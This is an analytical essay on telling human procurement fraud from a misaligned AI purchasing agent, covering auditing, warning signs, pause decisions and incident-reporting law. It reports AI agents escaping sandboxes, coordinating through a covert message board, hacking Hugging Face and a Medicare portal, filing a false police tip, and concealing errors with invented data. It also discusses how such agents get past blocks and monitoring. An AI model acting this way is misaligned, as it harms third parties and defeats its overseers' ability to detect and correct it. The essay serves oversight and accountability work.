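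A comparison of AI models needs similar protection. If the vendor of model X chooses and pays the people who decide which files contain misconduct, their counts may be no more reliable than the old pollution reports.

### When the comparison fails

Accurate counts can still mislead if the ministries or models differ in other ways, such as the work they do. If a ministry gives its urgent purchases to X and its routine ones to Y, X will face more deadlines too short for a tender and will probably split more contracts, even if the two models are identical. Comparing only similar purchases helps, as it did in Russia, but the auditor can match purchases only on what the files record. Assigning each purchase to a model at random is safer, as long as officials can't cancel and resubmit a request until they get the model they want.

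Agencies may also choose a model because it suits them. Suppose X and Y each handle 1,000 purchases, with the misconduct rates in the invented table, but the corrupt ministry prefers X because it asks fewer questions about purchases. If 900 of X's purchases and 100 of Y's come from the corrupt ministry, X's overall rate is 20.2% and Y's is 3.8%. X looks more than five times as bad as Y, although it is only two percentage points worse in each ministry. If the corrupt ministry preferred Y in the same proportions, X's overall rate would be 5.8% and Y's 18.2%, so X, the faulty model, would look much safer.

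Comparing the models within each ministry removes this distortion as long as both ministries use both models. If the corrupt ministry uses only X and the clean one uses only Y, the auditor has just two rates, 22% and 2%, and cannot calculate how much of the 20-point difference comes from the ministry and how much from the model.

Two agencies that both say they use model X may be running different versions of it. A ministry can fine-tune a model, or train it further on its own examples, perhaps including years of rigged purchases. The resulting fault would appear only in that ministry and look like the work of its officials. The ministry's records would have caused the fault, but dismissing the officials wouldn't remove it from that copy of the model. The auditor should record the exact version each agency uses and test the altered copy on files from a ministry where the fault hasn't appeared.

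An agent that copies the ministry's old files can show the same habit without any change to the model. If Y and X are equally prone to copying, the copied splits will raise both models' rates and add to the 18-point gap between the ministries. To find out how much they add, the auditor could vary the files as a third factor, showing the agent only a set of lawful files for a randomly chosen half of the corrupt ministry's purchases. If the agent's rate fell from 20% to 8% on those purchases, the old files would account for about 12 of the 18 points. As in a replay, the agents would have to start without saved notes.

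Getting the data would often be the hardest part. Each ministry has only its own files, and a secretive one may refuse to share them. The vendor may be able to see that X splits contracts for customers in six countries, but it has a commercial reason, and perhaps a contractual duty, to keep quiet. Agencies could protect most secrets by telling an independent body only how many purchases each model handled and how many splits they found among them. But a corrupt agency can falsify these counts as easily as a file, so the independent body would still need to check some of the purchases itself, using suppliers' invoices and bank records.

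## How early warning signs are missed

An auditor replays an agent's orders or compares models only after something has looked wrong. Ideally, the auditor is responding to a warning sign, a minor act or pattern that, if read correctly, would reveal misalignment before it does serious harm. Suppose that in February, months before the laptop orders, the ministry's agent bought €54,000 of printer toner in two orders of €27,000. The toner arrived and the price was fair. Anyone who had investigated then could have changed the delivery target or told the developer while only a toner purchase was at stake.

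A ministry could fail to act on an early sign of AI misalignment in three ways. Nobody may notice the sign, somebody may notice it but blame officials for the AI's behavior, or somebody may understand it and keep quiet. Better monitoring would help when nobody notices the sign, but it would not prevent suppression. That requires a way to report the sign without going through whoever wants it kept quiet.

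### What routine rule-breaking does to a sign

Suppose the ministry's accounting software flags any two similar orders that together exceed €50,000. It might raise one flag a year in an honest office, and somebody would look into it. If an office splits thirty contracts a year, the software raises at least thirty flags, and sooner or later an irritated manager switches the check off, so nobody sees the toner orders. Even if the check stays on, a few extra splits are hard to detect statistically when the usual number is already high.

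Staff who do see the orders will probably blame the officials, and each split that passes without trouble makes them less likely to ask. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process in her 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger and called it the normalisation of deviance. On several earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The design did not allow for this, but the shuttles kept returning safely, so engineers and managers came to accept some damage, and then more. In January 1986 a seal failed and seven people died. In Vaughan's account, people at NASA had mostly followed their procedures for accepting risk while their idea of what was normal gradually shifted.

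Lemieux and Abouzeid apply this idea to the companies that develop and test AI agents. It needs some adjusting for a corrupt ministry, where the people who rig contracts know they are breaking the law, but it fits the bystanders better. By the thirtieth split contract, a clerk who files orders and found the first one odd sees splitting as the office's normal way of buying things. When the toner orders come through, the clerk assumes that somebody wanted them that way.

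That is a reasonable guess where corruption is common, but nobody tests it. Meanwhile, the agent's own splits enter the purchasing files, where the agent and any later model can copy them.

Officials may also suppress a warning sign because investigating it could expose corruption in their office. Suppose the head of IT works out that no official ordered the toner splits. Reporting this would bring in an auditor to examine how the office splits contracts, and the auditor would also find the thirty splits made by people. Even an official who has never handled a toner contract therefore has a reason to keep quiet. Another might be pleased, since an agent that splits contracts unasked saves a corrupt buyer the risk of asking. If that official knowingly leaves the fault in place to profit from it, the case becomes insider misuse as well as misalignment.

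People can suppress warning signs without that sort of greed. If the people at Fujitsu and the Post Office who knew about Horizon's bugs had admitted them, they would have called earlier convictions into question.

### Frauds that come to light because somebody talks

Investigators most often learn about human fraud from tips. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), analyses 2,402 cases that examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, compared with 15% for internal audit and 13% for management review. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, so employee tips exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds.

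An AI agent that acts alone gives employees much less to report than a human insider does. It has no accomplice who might confess or fall out with it, and it makes no phone calls that colleagues could overhear. ACFE found that 84% of fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural red flag. A typical one would be an official spending far more than their salary, but an agent has no private life in which to show such signs.

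An outside firm that wanted the toner business might still complain to the auditor, but it would almost certainly accuse the officials, because they are the ones who rig contracts in this ministry. The tip would be useful, but it would start the auditor off looking at the wrong culprit.

Tips can also go to the wrong person. When whistleblowers didn't use a formal channel, 32% of them went first to their direct supervisor, who in the ministry could be the deputy head. In the ACFE figures, frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, while frauds by owners or executives lasted 23 months. Senior people may be better at hiding what they do or at discouraging reports, but the figures don't show which explanation is right.

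These are all frauds that somebody discovered and an examiner chose to submit, and more than two-fifths come from the United States and Canada. Offices where staff are too frightened to talk will be under-represented, because many of their frauds are never discovered. The 43% figure therefore probably overstates how well tips work as a safeguard in an opaque institution.

The typical fraud in the study went undetected for 12 months. If the ministry took that long to question the toner orders, a host that keeps text for 30 days would have deleted the relevant records 11 months earlier. The ministry might also have replaced the model by then, which would make a replay difficult.

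### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented series of missed signs comes from OpenAI, which kept far better records than most ministries and had no bribery to conceal. In the summer of 2026, it was testing models on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The tests ran in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, but the agents could reach an internal store of software packages called Artifactory. They used it as a message board and exploited flaws in it to get onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to look for answers to the exercises.

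The timeline below follows OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote a first stray file to Artifactory | No recorded response |
| 12 May | One agent, lacking a file it needed, left a note asking others to upload it | No recorded response |
| 13 May | Other agents began to find such notes | No recorded response |
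| 26 May | Used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory | No recorded response that day |
| 27 June | Probed other machines on the network | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the exercises and the message board. On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
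| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders found the break-in, rebuilt the system and let the tests resume |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and made a new message board out of folder names | No recorded response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No recorded response at OpenAI |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agent was responsible |
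| 17 July | | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Took control of more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI back to the exercises, with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | | The two companies compared evidence and found the link |
| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |

By then, many agents were involved. Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the activity for Redwood Research and the evaluator METR, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board between 7 and 13 July, of which 700 joined the attack.

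The note of 12 May came seventy days before the public disclosure. It recorded an almost harmless act, in which an agent used a password that OpenAI had given it to ask for a missing file. Few people would have stopped a training run over that. The activity in late May was harder to excuse. About six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a team saw that agents had reached the internet against the rules. OpenAI's report does not mention any response.

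The responders on 27 June knew that agents were responsible, that the agents had a message board, and that Artifactory was giving them a way into the rest of the network. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. A plausible guess is that they expected a hacking exercise to produce hacking, so they took the alert as a sign that the test was working. If so, the exercise gave them an innocent explanation for the alert, much as a crooked deputy head would offer one for the toner orders.

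The alert also seems not to have gone beyond the people who handled it. OpenAI says that more than a week later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. Someone who knew about the events of late May and 27 June as well as the outage would have had a much better chance of seeing the pattern.

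After the outage, OpenAI treated the problem as a security hole. It withdrew the shared password, blocked the vulnerable routes and warned the software's maker. These steps were sensible, but the agents were back on the internet by 8 July, a day after the tests resumed. The repairs had addressed how the agents got out, but not what made them try. The ministry would make the same mistake if it responded to the toner orders only by changing the agent's password.

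Missing the signs may also have made the fault worse. The research model behind most of the attack was in training while the first message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one of the training runs that contributed to this model, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. A purchasing agent that learns from its own saved notes could get worse in a similar way if nobody corrects an early split.

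From 16 to 20 July, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken in but not who ran it, and it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agents were OpenAI's, but the company hadn't connected them with the attack, even after its own alert on 19 July. It made the connection when it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and it then contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory in its own investigation. Two secretive ministries in the same position might never have exchanged that information.

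Most public information about May and June comes from OpenAI's own account. METR (2026) and Redwood Research had six days on OpenAI's premises and focused on the period from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, which is mildly damaging to admit. Its account describes no deliberate suppression, though a company would be unlikely to volunteer that.

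OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which has an AI system read models' reasoning traces, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may be right, but the company made this judgement about an incident it already understood. The claim is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch the next incident, which may look quite different.

### Weeks between the act and the warning

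In two other cases from 2026, the people affected waited much longer to find out. Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents the government gave to parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September it e-mailed the responsible agency at an address for tips from the public, and staff first saw the message the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the e-mail arrived.

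The portal had blocked the agent, but the prime minister said the agent "found a way around those blocks" (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). A blocked request can serve as a warning if someone reads the record of it. The prime minister said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

On 18 July, an Anthropic model that was supposed to be trying out randomly chosen websites found a Philadelphia police form about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip, posing as a possible witness. Anthropic told the police that it had discovered this on 28 September, according to Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*. Geo News (2026) reports that the police heard about it in the week ending 9 October. The tip had gone to their spam,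 which kept it from detectives but also meant that nobody in Philadelphia had a reason to question who or what had written it.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 11 July | 19 June | 18 July |
| Developer discovers its agent's role | 20 July, after 9 days | By 12 August, after up to 54 days | 28 September, after 72 days |
| Developer tells those affected | 20 July | 10 September, at least 29 days later | 5–9 October, 7 to 11 days later |
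| Total delay | 9 days | 83 days | 79 to 83 days |
| Had those affected noticed? | Yes, but not whose agent it was | No | Only as spam |

In the quickest case, the victim caught the intruder by itself and announced it. When victims notice nothing, discovery depends on the developer deciding to look. GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* reports that neither Anthropic nor the three organisations its models had entered knew about the intrusions. Anthropic found them by reviewing about 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. Conger, Swanson and Kang's *OpenAI’s systems meddled with US government sites after going rogue* reports the same pattern at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, which all learned of their incidents only afterwards.

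An agent can lengthen the delay by hiding its mistakes. TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models* reports that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes to itself to conceal errors from its user and invented historical data to cover them up. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* adds that this happened many times. A supervisor would use small errors as warning signs. If the ministry's agent left itself a note to describe split orders as separate requests, its monthly reports would show fewer problems even as its conduct got worse.

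The weeks between discovery and notice are harder to interpret. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. Conger and colleagues report that its chief executive said the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked" and was ranking incidents by severity. A backlog is believable with billions of runs to review, but outsiders can't distinguish it from deliberate silence, and a corrupt office could use a backlog as an excuse. Legal reporting deadlines could shorten this delay, but they usually start only when someone learns of the incident, so they wouldn't have shortened the 72 days in the Philadelphia case.

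All of these delays come from developers with money, security teams and direct access to their own models, so applying them to a weak or corrupt institution is an inference. I would be surprised if such an institution were faster on average, since it may lack both the records and anyone to search them. But it would have far less to search. The ministry's agent might place two thousand orders a year, which one determined person could read in a few weeks if the ministry were willing to employ someone to do it.

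The figures also leave out incidents that nobody has found yet. If an agent did something in June that is discovered next year or never, that delay isn't counted. The true average delay is therefore probably longer than the disclosed cases suggest.

### Signs that still mean something amid corruption

An ordinary split contract is poor evidence that an agent in a corrupt office is misaligned, so the auditor needs signs that corrupt officials working with an aligned agent would rarely produce.

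Suppose the auditor finds splits that benefit no official, and that such splits turn up in 50% of offices with a faulty agent and 4% of offices with a sound one. The likelihood ratio is 12.5, so the finding raises the probability of a faulty agent from 5% to about 40%. Ordinary splits in the more corrupt of the two invented countries raise it to 9.5%. These percentages are also invented, but they show why one peculiar order can be stronger evidence of a faulty agent than a dozen familiar ones.

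| Sign | Why corruption explains it badly | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An act that benefits no official | People seldom risk prison for nothing | An official wanted to save time, or the agent misread the limit | Who owns the winning firm, and whether the agent also avoids tenders for the smaller lots |
| The act recurs after the staff change | The people who might have ordered it have gone | The old instructions, files and targets are still in place | Whether it stops when someone replaces them |
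| The same odd act in unrelated offices | Officials who don't know each other can't easily have agreed on it | One vendor gave every office the same settings | Whether offices with other settings show it |
| The agent conceals something trivial | Nobody in the office had a reason to hide it | The software tidies files automatically, or someone asked for short reports | Whether successes disappear as well as errors |
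| The agent tries other routes after a refusal | Nobody told it to persist, and the task was routine | The software is set to try alternatives when a connection fails | Whether the other routes needed access that nobody had granted |

Acts that benefit nobody are good evidence against bribery, but the auditor has to be sure that the benefit isn't hidden. The firm that won a contract might belong to an official's cousin with a different surname, or the official may expect a job there in two years. Even if nobody benefits, the agent may have innocently misread something, so the act suggests that the agent is the source of the problem but doesn't establish that it is misaligned.

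These acts are also among the least likely to produce a tip. A bribe creates jealous colleagues and angry competitors, but a toner purchase split into two orders, both from the cheapest supplier, gives nobody much reason to complain. An auditor who waits for complaints will therefore hear mostly about the split orders that corruption explains best. To find the others, the auditor has to read a random sample of orders that nobody has complained about.

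Recurrence after a change of staff is limited evidence that an agent is misaligned. It can rule out the official who left, if that person no longer has access or influence, but it doesn't rule out corruption in the office. New officials may belong to the same network, and an agent can keep following a corrupt instruction that its author forgot to delete. The evidence is much stronger if the ministry also wiped the agent's saved notes, rewrote its instructions and removed the old files.

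Matching acts in unrelated offices are the most informative of these signs, especially when the details make no sense locally. Officials in every ministry with a €50,000 limit have the same temptation to place orders of €48,000, so finding such orders in ten ministries proves little. But if an agency in another country, where the limit is €140,000, also splits its purchases into lots of €48,000, no local official would gain from it. The cause is probably something the offices share, such as the model or the vendor's settings. Replaying the purchases with the settings changed could show which.

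Someone has to see both offices to recognize the warning sign. A clerk in each ministry sees an odd lot size and dismisses it.

### Will better-watched users see the problem first?

On an optimistic view, other organisations will catch the problem even if the ministry doesn't. The ministry didn't build its model, and thousands of other organisations may be using the same one, some with honest staff, complete logs and auditors who read them. If the model tends to split contracts, those users should notice first, because the splits stand out where people rarely cheat. They then tell the developer, who corrects the model, and the corrupt ministry gets a better agent without having investigated anything.

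The invented comparison of the two ministries supports the first part of this argument, since the auditor needed far fewer files to detect the model's fault in the clean ministry. The events of July 2026 support the idea that news of an incident can spread between organizations. Hugging Face's announcement helped OpenAI identify what its own agents had done, and OpenAI's disclosure came before the review in which Anthropic found three previously unnoticed intrusions.

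Still, the argument assumes that the better-watched users would meet the same fault, and they may not, because an agent's conduct depends on much more than the model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during the same hacking exercises under different set-ups. With the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT customers get, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. These tests were preliminary and covered hacking, not purchasing, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its customers are safe, but even a much smaller effect would weaken the argument.

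Suppose the agent breaks a rule in 1 of every 100 purchases under the ministry's own instructions, and in 1 of every 10,000 under the vendor's standard ones. An office that makes 1,000 purchases a year would see ten cases a year under the ministry's instructions and one a decade under the standard ones. A well-run office using the standard instructions would probably call its single case a glitch if it found it. A thousand such offices would together see about a hundred cases a year, enough to reveal a pattern, but only if somebody collects the reports.

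The difficulty of the work matters as well. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given solved one. AISI likewise suspected that nearly impossible tasks push models to break rules. A corrupt ministry that sets impossible deadlines will regularly put its agent under the pressure that leads to splitting, while an honest ministry that sets deadlines a tender can meet may never do so.

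Some faults exist in only one place, so even careful checks elsewhere will not reveal them. Examples include faults caused by further training on a ministry's own files or by an instruction that a local contractor slipped into the settings.

Old versions of a model cause a slower problem. A developer may find a fault and correct it in the next release, and careful users will upgrade. But a ministry that runs downloaded weights on its own servers can keep using the faulty version for years. As other users upgrade, fewer people watch the old version for problems, and eventually its only user may be a ministry that nobody can inspect.

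Close monitoring doesn't guarantee a quick response either. OpenAI was better placed than anyone to understand its own agents, and a team there saw the forbidden internet access in late May. The optimistic argument holds only if somebody sees the sign, recognises it, passes it on and corrects the model, and the correction then reaches the ministry.

The argument is strong for a current, unmodified model that runs on its developer's servers, follows the vendor's usual instructions and does ordinary work. There, the auditor may well hear about a fault from abroad before finding it at home, and should certainly ask other users. The argument weakens with each local change. The ministry's agent works from a rigged archive towards a deadline that no open tender can meet, so users elsewhere could run the same model for years without seeing it split an order.

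## What to do before the cause is known

The ministry's auditor can't wait for users elsewhere to find the fault. The host may delete its records within weeks, the agent is still buying things, and the deputy head still has a login. All eight explanations for the laptop orders remain open, but four steps make sense under every one of them, roughly in this order:

1. Copy the records to somebody outside the ministry's chain of command.
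2. Suspend the agent's permission to place orders and the suspected official's access at the same moment.
3. Keep the exact model version, its settings and its instructions.
4. Open one inquiry into the official and another into the agent.

Copying the evidence comes first because later steps can destroy it. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that when OpenAI rebuilt its package store after the outage of 4 July, the rebuild erased the message board its agents had been using. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) adds that the text an agent is working from may exist only while the agent runs, so switching off the server can erase it.

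The auditor should first request copies of records from the host, the suppliers and the banks, and ask them to keep the request quiet. The auditor should then copy the ministry's own files, ideally on the day of the suspension. If the agent is doing serious harm, stopping it has to come before copying. Cancelling the agent's credentials is better than shutting down the machine, because cancelling them leaves its working memory intact.

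Both suspensions are needed because neither is enough alone. If the auditor suspends only the agent, the deputy head can still edit the files and blame the agent. If the auditor suspends only the deputy head, a faulty agent keeps splitting orders, and a sound one may keep following an instruction the deputy head left behind. The agent will also need a new key, since the deputy head may have a copy of the old one. The deputy head should stay on full pay, because nobody has established guilt.

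It helps to limit how long an agent can keep running while people investigate its activity. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI now requires its responders to pause any activity that they can't clear within 30 minutes. A ministry using an agent to buy toner could allow two working days.

The auditor should preserve the current model version and its instructions. A vendor that hears about the splits may try to help by updating the model or rewriting the instructions the same day, and a replay would then test a different agent. If the ministry runs downloaded weights, the auditor should copy them, including any changes from further training.

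The inquiries into the official and the agent should be separate. In the earlier example, a confession would close the official's case but leave about a 5% chance that the agent is faulty. Each inquiry needs its own staff and deadline, but the two should share evidence. The vendor shouldn't choose who examines the agent. A member of METR's staff told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A panel advising Governor Gavin Newsom has suggested that officials consider assigning the evaluators themselves.

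### When a pause is worth its cost

Pausing the agent for the few days that copying takes is cheap. Keeping it paused for a month is a bigger decision. Let p be the probability that the agent is faulty, H the harm that a pause would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the pause. On average the pause prevents p × H, so it is worth having when:

> p × H > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ H

Suppose a month without the agent costs the ministry €30,000 in temporary staff and late deliveries. The probabilities below come from the earlier example of a country where half the purchasing offices are corrupt.

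| What the auditor knows | Probability of a fault | Harm needed, as a multiple of the cost | Harm needed in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts were split | 9.5% | 10.5 | €316,000 |
| An official provably ordered the splits | 5% | 20 | €600,000 |
| An official ordered them, and the agent failed a replay | 34% | 2.9 | €88,000 |
| Contracts were split, and the agent failed a replay | 51% | 2.0 | €59,000 |

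If splitting the €192,000 laptop purchase raised its price by 10%, the public paid €19,200 more. A full pause at 9.5% would be justified only if the agent would split more than 16 purchases of that size in a month. It probably wouldn't, so on these figures the auditor should let the agent resume most of its work while the inquiry continues.

A narrower restriction is much easier to justify. Suppose that requiring somebody from another ministry to approve every order above €25,000 costs €2,000 a month and would stop 80% of the harm. At a probability of 9.5%, the restriction pays for itself if the harm exceeds about €26,000 a month, or €50,000 at 5%, and two or three laptop purchases would be enough to cause that much harm.

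H covers only future harm that the pause would prevent, so money already lost doesn't count. It should also allow for what people do while the agent is off. If the deputy head's colleagues go back to splitting contracts by hand, the pause may prevent very little.

The probability must also account for sound agents that may still be carrying out a corrupt instruction. In the invented country, 525 offices had split contracts, and 475 of them had corrupt officials and a sound agent. If half of those 475 agents would go on splitting contracts after the official had left, the chance that a given agent would do so is about 55%, not 9.5%. The harm would then need to be only 1.8 times the cost. Once the auditor has a safe copy of the agent's instructions and saved notes, replacing the originals with clean ones removes most of this extra risk.

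Nobody knows the true share of faulty agents, and the earlier range of guesses put the probability after the splits between 2% and 33%. The harm needed to justify the pause is therefore 50 times the cost of the pause at the low end and 3 times at the high end. An auditor who would make the same choice at both ends doesn't need to settle the prior. Otherwise, a replay test is probably the best next step, since it changes the probability a lot for little money.

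### When the public depends on the agent

Late laptops are a nuisance, but the same ministry might use an agent to order insulin for hospitals or pay disability benefits. Pausing that agent could hurt patients and claimants within days, though they had no part in choosing it. Their losses belong in C even though they don't appear in the ministry's budget.

CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes Newsom's interest in a "kill switch" for dangerous AI programs. In November his panel recommended letting state officials order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain its system. Such a shutdown may be justified when an agent is attacking power stations. It would be far too broad a response to a suspected purchasing fault, because shutting down a model at its developer could cut off every customer who relies on it, including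 hospitals in countries with no problem.

Taking away the power under suspicion usually doesn't require shutting down the service. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, recommend giving any AI system only the permissions its task requires and checking in advance whether its failure would spread to other systems. An agent that orders insulin could keep counting stock and drafting orders while a pharmacist approves them. It could also be limited to repeating last month's order, with no ability to change the quantity or supplier. Albania's Diella could likewise keep helping people with documents if any future role in tenders were suspended.

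These arrangements need preparation. If a ministry dismissed its buyers when it brought in the agent, it has nobody to take over, and its officials can truthfully say that a pause would be a disaster. C is easiest to reduce before anything goes wrong, by keeping a few trained people and a month's reserve of whatever the public can't do without.

### How an over-reaction can help the wrong people

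Announcing that "we have switched off the faulty AI" sounds responsible, but it can provide cover for human misconduct because people may stop asking about the deputy head. The announcement should therefore say that the cause is unknown and that there are two inquiries. Headlines may still leave out these details, which is another reason to suspend the AI and the deputy head at the same time.

The agent may also be acting honestly. Suppose it has begun running open tenders that the office used to avoid, and reporting suspicious bids to an outside auditor. The people it exposed would want it switched off, and a rule that pauses any agent after one complaint would let them stop it. They could even cause the misbehavior themselves by planting an instruction in a supplier's offer, then report the agent for following it.

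The pause rule can account for this if C includes the fraud the agent prevents. If that is €40,000 a month, the cost of the pause rises from €30,000 to €70,000. At 9.5%, the harm avoided would have to exceed €737,000. Someone outside the ministry should make the decision, and the pause should end automatically after, say, 30 days unless that person gives written reasons to extend it. During the pause, the agent can keep reading bids and reporting suspicious ones, provided it can't place orders.

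False alarms are the hardest danger to avoid, because a sensible policy will produce many of them. If an auditor restricts every agent with a 9.5% chance of a fault, about 90 of every 100 restrictions will fall on sound agents. After repeated inquiries that find nothing, staff will start approving orders without reading them. Telling staff the expected false alarm rate at the start should help, as should keeping most restrictions light enough that nobody resents them.

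The words officials use to describe an incident also matter. Stix and colleagues warn that vague definitions of "loss of control" encourage false alarms and make real early signs harder to recognise. They propose three degrees, from a "deviation", which causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, up to human extinction. Four split laptop orders are a deviation at most. A minister who calls them the work of a rogue AI will find it harder to get attention when an agent does something worse.

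### Who the law requires to report

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require some AI incidents to be reported, but the duty falls mainly on companies that build AI and less on institutions that use it.

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the duty falls on a "frontier developer", which means whoever trained, or began to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer has to report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines as any of the following:

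- Someone accesses, changes or steals the model's weights without authority, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. The risk has to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an unsupervised cyberattack.
- Loss of control of the model causes death or injury.
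- The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

The laptop orders meet none of these. An agent that hid its splits from the ministry would not meet them either, because the only deception the law covers is deception of the developer.

The AI Act has separate channels for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. A "provider" is, roughly, whoever develops a system or model and supplies it or puts it into use under their own name. A "serious incident" is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Pustozerova and colleagues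 note that the trigger is harm, so an agent that an attacker has taken over but not yet used to cause harm would not trigger a report.

| | SB 53 | AI Act, Article 73 | AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations | Provider of a high-risk system | Provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 15 days from awareness at the latest, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay |
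| Who receives the report | California's Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour report a suitable authority such as the police | A national authority, or the EU's AI Office if one company built both model and system | The AI Office |

Article 73 suits an unsolved case rather well. The provider must report once a causal link between the system and the harm is reasonably likely, without waiting for proof. Until it has told the authorities, it also may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later finding about the cause.

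The article has applied since 2 August 2026. But according to Pustozerova and colleagues, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus has postponed the main high-risk requirements to December 2027 for one group of uses and August 2028 for another, so there may be few reports before then. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who qualifies for public benefits, but not buying office equipment.

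### A foreign ministry with downloaded weights

Now suppose the ministry is outside both the United States and the EU, and runs the agent on its own servers from weights it downloaded.

SB 53 doesn't require this ministry to report, because the ministry didn't train the model. Further training on its old purchasing files wouldn't change that unless the ministry used an enormous amount of computing power. The original developer still has a duty to report, since the law covers incidents "pertaining to" its models and treats releasing a model for others to copy as deployment. But the developer's 15 days to report start when it discovers the incident, and it can't see what happens on the ministry's servers. A letter from the auditor could start the 15 days if the incident were grave enough and the developer were under California's jurisdiction. For models trained with less computing power than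 the law's threshold, the law only encourages reports.

The AI Act generally covers providers that supply systems in the EU, operators located there, and outsiders whose systems produce output that people use there. Albania is not a member state, so a ministry there that bought laptops for its own staff would fall outside all three groups. An order sent to a German supplier is arguably output used in the EU, but that argument seems weak, and even if it succeeded, a split purchase wouldn't be a serious incident.

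Lemieux and Abouzeid tentatively conclude that neither law covers the operator. That is right for SB 53 but a little too strong for the AI Act. Once the Act's postponed requirements apply, Article 26 will require operators of high-risk systems to inform the provider and the authorities of serious incidents. A ministry in the EU that built its own high-risk agent from downloaded weights could also be the provider. It would then have to report its own incidents, and a corrupt ministry is unlikely to do so promptly.

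California's law has missed much larger events than split contracts. It didn't cover the OpenAI intrusion, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers that omission a mistake. In September Newsom asked state agencies how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents", and his panel has since recommended wider reporting and a 48-hour deadline. These are still proposals, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so the details will matter outside California. It lists how to sort incident reports among the state's early choices.

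Reporting will almost certainly be voluntary for the ministry's auditor. The pause rule still applies to the decision to report, with a very small C. If writing a report takes €500 of staff time and the chance of a fault is 5%, the report is worth sending if it could prevent €10,000 of harm anywhere.

### What to put in an incident report

Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to list what a report about an agent should contain. They had attacks on agents in mind, but they suggest that the same description could serve when the agent itself caused the incident. Much of the list covers records that the auditor will already have copied, such as messages, reasoning traces and tool commands. Its most useful idea is to record what the system's design allowed separately from what happened. For the laptops, such a comparison might look like this:

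| | What the design allowed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent may place orders under €50,000 alone | It placed four, and nobody looked at them |
| Tools | Purchasing system, e-mail and old files | It read 31 old files, then used the purchasing system four times |
| Other agents | None | It started a helper to compare the offers |
| Identity and delegation | It acts for the head of purchasing with its own key | The request came through the deputy head's session |

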